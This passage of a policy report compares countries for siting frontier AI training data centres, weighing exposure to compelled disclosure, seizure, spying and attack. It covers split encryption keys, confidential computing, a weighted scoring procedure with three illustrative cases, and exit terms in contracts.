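Keeping the keys in a different country from the encrypted files, as in the Norwegian example, makes seized disks unreadable. CMS argues that American authorities probably can't compel a cloud company to hand over encrypted files if it has no lawful access to the key, because the company can't identify the files they requested.

A government can still obtain encryption keys held in its country. Splitting a key among people in several countries can prevent any one government from obtaining it by pressuring the people on its territory.

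In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key among several people. Suppose the key is the number 7. The developer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. It gives one person the point (1, 10), another the point (2, 13) and a third the point (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and find the key where it crosses the vertical axis. One person alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps round like a clock.

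If each holder gets a point on a parabola that encodes the key, any three holders can recover the key but two can't. A developer could place five holders in Norway, Canada, Japan, Switzerland and the United States. No two of those governments could then recover the key from the holders on their own soil, and the developer could lose touch with two holders without losing its files. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, has similarly given shares of a backup key to seven people from different countries, and any five can recover it.

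If the key holders are employees, the company can get the key by asking them, so a judge can order it to instruct them to cooperate. Independent holders with a contractual right to refuse would make this harder, but the judge might treat the contract as an attempt to evade the court and fine the company anyway.

Training also restarts too often for people on three continents to approve every use of the key. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days, more than eight a day, while training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips. A developer would have to let a computer release the working key automatically, and whoever controlled that computer would control access. Split keys are therefore more useful for backups and finished models than for a run in progress.

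### Why training needs readable weights

Encryption turns a weight such as 0.5 into a number that looks random. This causes no problems while the weights are stored on a disk, but a chip can't train with encrypted weights. At each step, the chip multiplies the training data by the weights, compares the result with the right answer and calculates how to correct each weight. If the weights were encrypted, these calculations would give meaningless results.

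Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, but it is commonly at least thousands of times slower than ordinary arithmetic. That rules it out for a training run that already takes months on hundreds of thousands of chips.

The weights have to be readable in the chips' memory throughout the training run. An operator with full control of an ordinary machine can copy that memory, even if every disk and cable uses encryption and the developer has never shared the key. A government that can compel the operator can try to use the same access.

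### Confidential computing

Confidential computing uses chip features to keep the operator from reading data in use. The chip blocks other software on the machine from a protected area of memory and encrypts data that leaves it. The processor still works with unencrypted weights inside the protected area.

Before sending the weights, the developer needs to know that the remote machine is in this protected mode. The chip produces a report on its hardware and software and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. A key server in another country releases the decryption key only if the signature is valid and the software matches an approved version. A machine on which the operator had secretly installed a copying program would fail the check.

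Protection causes little slowdown when a model only answers users. In a 2024 benchmark led by the company Phala, it slowed typical queries on Nvidia's H100 chip by less than 7 percent. Protection slows training much more because the chips constantly exchange corrections, and H100s had to encrypt and decrypt each exchange. Researchers at the University of Southern California reported in 2025 that a training step on four protected H100s took eight times as long on average as on unprotected ones, and almost 42 times as long in the worst case.

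Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can encrypt the links between them in hardware, and the company says they run at nearly the same speed with protection on. Its Rubin generation extends the protection across a rack of 72 chips. No one independent of Nvidia appears to have measured the slowdown in a training run on tens of thousands of either chip. At a site that writes off $8 billion a year, a 5 percent slowdown would waste about $400 million of computing annually, and an eightfold slowdown would make the site useless for frontier training.

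In 2025, researchers with physical access to the machines broke confidential computing protections. A host state can get the same access by sending police into the building, so confidential computing protects a developer better against a curious operator or a remote hacker than against a determined host state.

The developer also has to trust the chipmaker, because the check depends on secret keys built into the chips. Outside China, nearly all makers of frontier training chips are American. Even if a French developer trained in France with a French operator and kept its own encryption keys in Paris, American officials could still try to compel the chipmaker whose signature it relies on to confirm that the machines are safe.

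## Comparing sites: a procedure and three worked cases

Once a developer has studied power, law, spying and safeguards in several countries, it still has to rank the countries. Published siting guides help only partly. The engineering consultancy Ramboll recommends comparing power, connectivity, climate and community support. The think tank ORF Middle East (2026) adds the host country's data-sovereignty rules. *Sovereignty Gap in Compute* (2026), from the American infrastructure think tank Aii, covers more of the relevant risks. Its seven dimensions include physical isolation, the supply chain and jurisdiction.

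### The procedure

1. Rank the exposures by harm. The developer divides 100 points among compelled disclosure, compelled assistance, stoppage or seizure, covert collection and physical attack, according to how much each would damage it. A company that publishes its weights has less to fear from theft than one that keeps them secret.
2. Strike out whatever no location changes. An American prosecutor can subpoena an American developer that trains in Texas or in Abu Dhabi, so that risk can't help it choose between them.
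3. Drop countries that can't supply the power in time.
4. Set a limit for any exposure that the developer would not accept at any price.
5. Score the remaining sites twice. Each exposure gets 0 to 10 for how likely it is over the site's life, first without safeguards and then with those the developer would actually pay for. Multiplying each score by its weight, adding the results and dividing by 100 gives a total out of 10. Lower is better.
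6. Vary the weights. If moving 10 points from one exposure to another changes the order, the sites are roughly tied.

Narrowing the list by power supply early saves a lot of legal research. *Power and place*, a guide to seven European countries by Slaughter and May and its partner law firms, found that access to power was the greatest constraint in all seven, including France, Germany and Britain.

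The developer should also allow for the time official approvals take. According to Clifford Chance's *Strategic AI infrastructure* (2025), nearly every EU country screens foreign investment, and AI infrastructure deals usually need clearance before they can close. An investor may face up to 25 parallel reviews, and buying a stake of 10 percent or less can trigger one.

Scoring a site twice shows how much it depends on its safeguards. If the site looks acceptable only because of a treaty, the developer knows what it would face if the host country withdrew from that treaty.

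### Why one total can mislead

Suppose covert collection has a weight of 35%. One site scores 9 on it and 0 on everything else, for a total of 3.15. Another scores 4 on every exposure, for a total of 4. The first site wins because its total is lower, although someone will almost certainly steal the model weights there. Adding up the scores is a mistake here because no amount of safety from drones can make up for an irreversible theft.

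The European Union uses both minimum ratings and a total score when it buys cloud services. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) rates each bidder from 0 to 4 on eight objectives, such as legal independence and control of the supply chain. It rejects any bidder below the minimum on any objective, then uses a weighted score to help rank the rest. The supply chain counts for 20 percent of that score and legal independence for only 10 percent, partly because the procurement rules already contain legal safeguards.

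CISPE, a trade body for European cloud companies, argued in *No Such Thing as “75% Sovereign”* (2025) that a service is either sovereign or not, and that the framework's score "averages the impossible with the irrelevant". The objection is fair if a buyer looks only at the score, since a bidder with no points for legal independence could still get 90 percent. A minimum level for legal independence would exclude that bidder.

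The European Commission used the framework to choose four providers for a €180 million contract in April 2026. Its *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026) encourages private organisations to use the framework too. A developer could use the same method but would need its own weights, because the Commission was measuring European control and a developer may be trying to avoid a European government.

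### An American developer: Texas or Abu Dhabi

Suppose an American developer needs 1 GW within 30 months. Based on the earlier figures, Texas would take 24 months and Abu Dhabi would take 22, or 28 if the war adds six. Both would meet the deadline.

The numbers in all three cases are invented to illustrate the procedure. The developer in this case keeps its weights secret and fears theft most.

| Exposure | Weight | Texas, before safeguards | Texas, after | Abu Dhabi, before safeguards | Abu Dhabi, after |
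|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compelled disclosure | 10 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Compelled assistance | 10 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Stoppage or seizure | 25 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Covert collection | 35 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Physical attack | 20 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 6.85 | 5.2 |

The safeguards at both sites include hardware limits on outgoing data. Abu Dhabi's also include foreign-held keys, an agreement between the two governments and stronger buildings. The safeguards lower Abu Dhabi's total more than Texas's, but Texas still scores lower on every exposure, so no change in the weights can reverse the ranking.

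Only speed or money could justify Abu Dhabi, and the developer can estimate how much of either it would need. If a theft would cost the developer $20 billion, and training in Abu Dhabi raises the chance of one by 10 percentage points, choosing Abu Dhabi adds $2 billion to the expected loss. At the earlier estimate of $450 million to $600 million for each month of delay, Abu Dhabi would have to be ready three to five months before Texas to make up for the risk of theft alone. In the model, Abu Dhabi was only two months faster even before the war. If the developer had set a limit of 4 for covert collection, it would reject Abu Dhabi without doing this calculation.

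OpenAI's stated reasons for its Abu Dhabi project have little to do with training, which is consistent with this result. *Introducing Stargate UAE* mentions Emirati investment in American sites, cooperation with the US government, and the chance to provide computing to the area within 2,000 miles, where up to half the world's population lives. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, described the company's job as listening to what countries want, including localised models.

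OpenAI was also finding plenty of capacity in the United States. In April 2026, its *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* announced that the company had already passed its 2029 target of securing 10 GW there, and had added more than 3 GW in 90 days.

### A French developer: France, Sweden or an American cloud in Ireland

A French developer needs 150 MW and is comparing sites in France, Sweden and Ireland, all of which can supply that power in time. In France and Sweden, the developer would own the chips and local companies would run the buildings. In Ireland, it would rent chips from an American cloud company. The developer has no business in the United States and is mainly worried about American legal orders.

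Sweden had a legal advantage over France in the earlier comparison, but that advantage is smaller for a French company. France can give orders to a French developer wherever it trains, so moving to Sweden would expose the developer to Swedish orders while most French ones still applied. The main exception is requisition, because France can take over a site only on its own territory. The developer also leaves the EU's AI Act and American chip licences out of the comparison, because they affect all three sites.

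| Exposure | Weight | France, before and after safeguards | Sweden, before and after | Ireland, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compelled disclosure | 30 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 7, 5 |
| Compelled assistance | 20 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 6, 5 |
| Stoppage or seizure | 20 | 4, 4 | 2, 2 | 5, 5 |
| Covert collection | 25 | 4, 3 | 5, 3 | 5, 4 |
| Physical attack | 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Total | 100 | 2.55, 2.3 | 2.75, 2.25 | 5.6, 4.55 |

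France is slightly ahead of Sweden before safeguards, but falls slightly behind once the developer encrypts its links across the Baltic. Moving 10 points of weight from stoppage to disclosure puts France ahead again, at 2.0 against Sweden's 2.25. The developer should treat the two as tied and choose on cost, electricity and staff. It might also allow extra time in France, because Richardson and colleagues found that delays, cancellations and similar setbacks affected 12 percent of projects on average, with higher rates in France and Ireland.

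The Irish site comes last under all these weightings, but it might open sooner because the cloud company already has the buildings. On the American figures used earlier, opening a 150 MW site a year earlier is worth roughly $800 million. The developer could use Ireland for models whose weights it plans to publish anyway, since an American order for those weights would do it little harm.

Mistral, a French developer, has chosen both France and Sweden. Linklaters, a law firm that advised the banks lending to the project, reports that the site near Paris will have 13,800 Nvidia chips for training Mistral's own models, bringing capacity to 44 MW. Mistral is also investing €1.2 billion in Sweden, where the local company EcoDataCenter will design, build and run a data centre at Borlänge that should open in 2027.

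Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said the company chose Sweden for its low-carbon energy, according to Tech.eu's *Mistral boss calls for European unity in AI race* (2026). In their press release, Mistral AI and EcoDataCenter (2026) also promise European autonomy and a "fully European AI stack". But the chips at Borlänge will come from Nvidia. The release also describes Mistral as having a strong presence in the United States, so American courts may have jurisdiction over Mistral itself. The choice between France and Sweden would then matter even less for avoiding American orders.

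Mistral needs less power than the largest American developers, so it can choose among more countries. The Swedish site will have 23 MW. That may change if Mistral reaches its goal of up to 1 GW in Europe by 2030. Stan (2026) reports in *France's energy advantage is its AI edge, if it keeps it* that Mistral wants France to reserve its nuclear power for European companies. If the government agreed, France would become a better choice for Mistral, and an American developer might have to rule it out.

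### An American developer that wants to escape American orders

An American developer that objects to its own government's orders might first move only its servers, say to France. If that isn't enough, it might move the whole company. Each move reduces the US government's power over it but doesn't eliminate it.

| What moves | What the United States loses | What the United States keeps |
|---|---|---|
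| Servers | Power to search or seize the machines itself | Orders to the company, and a stronger claim that its weights are exports |
| Incorporation | Its claim over the company as an American national | Jurisdiction over any remaining American business |
| Executives | Easy ways to question or penalise them | Claims over those who are American citizens or visit the country |
| Research staff | Searches of their offices and homes | Claims over citizens, and export rules for the American technology they use |
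| Investors | Pressure through American shareholders | Possible limits on future American investment |
| Customers | Revenue and bank accounts to fine or freeze | Little, if the developer really leaves the market |
| Chips | Nothing, if they are still American-designed | Export licences for new processors |

The Commission's framework suggests also asking where a company created its intellectual property and whether it could keep running if foreign suppliers withdrew support. Both questions are awkward for this developer, because Commerce could use export law to keep the company's existing code and models in California.

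Estimating how likely an order is to work after each move is more useful than counting the developer's remaining legal ties, because a judge may need only one. A developer that moves its headquarters, executives and servers out of the United States but keeps a sales office there still has a business that an American court can fine.

| Arrangement | Chance that an order for the weights works | Chance that an order to stop training works | Can the NSA target it as a foreign company? |
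|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the United States | 95% | 90% | No |
| Only the servers in France | 90% | 95% | No, if it uses a branch |
| Company in France, American customers kept | 65% | 70% | Yes |
| Company in France, no American business | 15% | 40% | Yes |

Moving only the servers does little to protect against an order for the weights, and it makes a stoppage more likely because the developer needs export licences for French staff. Moving the company helps much more, but most of the benefit comes from giving up American customers. The remaining 40 percent chance of a stoppage is due to the developer's need for American chips.

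Suppose American customers bring in $12 billion a year and half of that is profit. Leaving the American market would then cost the developer $6 billion a year. If there is a 10 percent chance each year of an order for the weights, and leaving cuts the order's chance of success from 65 to 15 percent, then leaving prevents a forced disclosure about once every 20 years. Over that time the developer would give up $120 billion in profit, so leaving makes sense only if one disclosure would do at least that much harm.

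France would gain most of the powers that the United States lost, and the developer would lose its protection as a "U.S. person". A developer that dislikes one American policy would probably do better to challenge it in court, as Anthropic did with some success against the Pentagon.

### Common errors

A developer may count the country where the building stands and forget the operator's home country. This error is easy to spot because the comparison lists only one government for each site. CMS's *Balancing sovereignty and innovation* warns against the opposite mistake of judging a provider by its "passport" rather than by who has practical, legal and technical control. The comparison should include both the operator's nationality, because that country's government could give it orders, and its technical control, which determines whether it could obey them.

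Another error is to treat a promise of data residency (keeping data in a particular region) as immunity from foreign orders. One sign of this error is a contract that names the place of storage but not who can log in or provide support. The residency promise itself may also have exceptions. According to Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*, customers can choose to have their requests processed in Europe, "subject to limited, safeguarded transfers to sub-processors" that may be elsewhere.

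A comparison based on today's law can go out of date. In February 2026 Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, told a technology conference that the country's position on AI "is not going to change tomorrow in a new tweet". Swedish policy may well be steadier than American policy, but a site can outlast several governments. Within six months in 2026, an American surveillance law expired, Germany reformed its intelligence services and both houses of Canada's parliament passed versions of a lawful-access bill. A developer can test its ranking by rescoring each country as if its pending bills had passed. If one bill changes which country ranks first, the choice depends on a forecast of whether that bill will pass.

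The most expensive error is building so much in one place that leaving is impractical. The UAE could revise its plan for a single campus after the Iranian threats because it had not yet built most of the campus. A tenant with a gigawatt of chips installed there would have had far fewer options.

To check for this error, the developer can compare the notice it would get with the time it needs to replace the site. If replacement takes 24 months and the host can end its legal guarantees on four months' notice, the developer might have to choose between 20 months under worse terms and 20 months without the site. On the earlier estimate of monthly delay costs, going without the site would cost $9 billion to $12 billion.

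### Contract terms that make it easier to leave

Clifford Chance advises companies to agree on exit terms in advance, including file formats, deadlines and who will do the work. For a training site, the operator could promise to keep the power and network running for at least 30 days after either side ends the lease. That is ample time to copy the weights and wipe the disks. Moving the chips takes longer and may need export licences, so the contract should name the company that must apply for them.

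The firm also recommends terms that let the parties adjust when trade rules or investment laws change. A developer could ask for the right to leave without penalty if a new law forced the operator to help decrypt the developer's data. It could also ask for control of its own encryption keys and for access logs that show whether they have been altered. Force majeure clauses excuse a party from its duties after events such as war, and the developer should make sure they also stop its rent.

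Operators have reason to resist early exits, because long commitments help them raise money. Mistral is selling European companies computing capacity that it has mostly not built yet. *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the buyers commit for about five years with no early exit. A developer that signed similar terms for a foreign site would be committed for that long even if the host country's laws changed.

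A reasonable compromise is to commit in stages, for example to 200 MW with an option on the next 300. The operator gets a firm customer for the part it is building now, and the developer can stop before it depends on the site. The developer will probably pay more per megawatt for this flexibility.

### Events that should reopen the decision

A yearly review will catch slow changes, but some events call for a new comparison at once:

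- The operator, its owner or the holder of the encryption keys changes.
- The host, the home state or the operator's state passes a law on compelled help, requisition or exports, or a court reinterprets one.
- A hostile state attacks or threatens a data centre in the host country.
- The host falls out with the United States.
- The power date slips by more than three months.
- The developer trains a much more capable model, so that theft would do more harm than it assumed when it set the weights.
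- The developer's own security improves enough to stop most remote attacks, so the host country matters more.

The developer should also repeat the comparison before it commits to each new phase. It has the most bargaining power then, because the host wants the investment and the developer can still put the next chips elsewhere.
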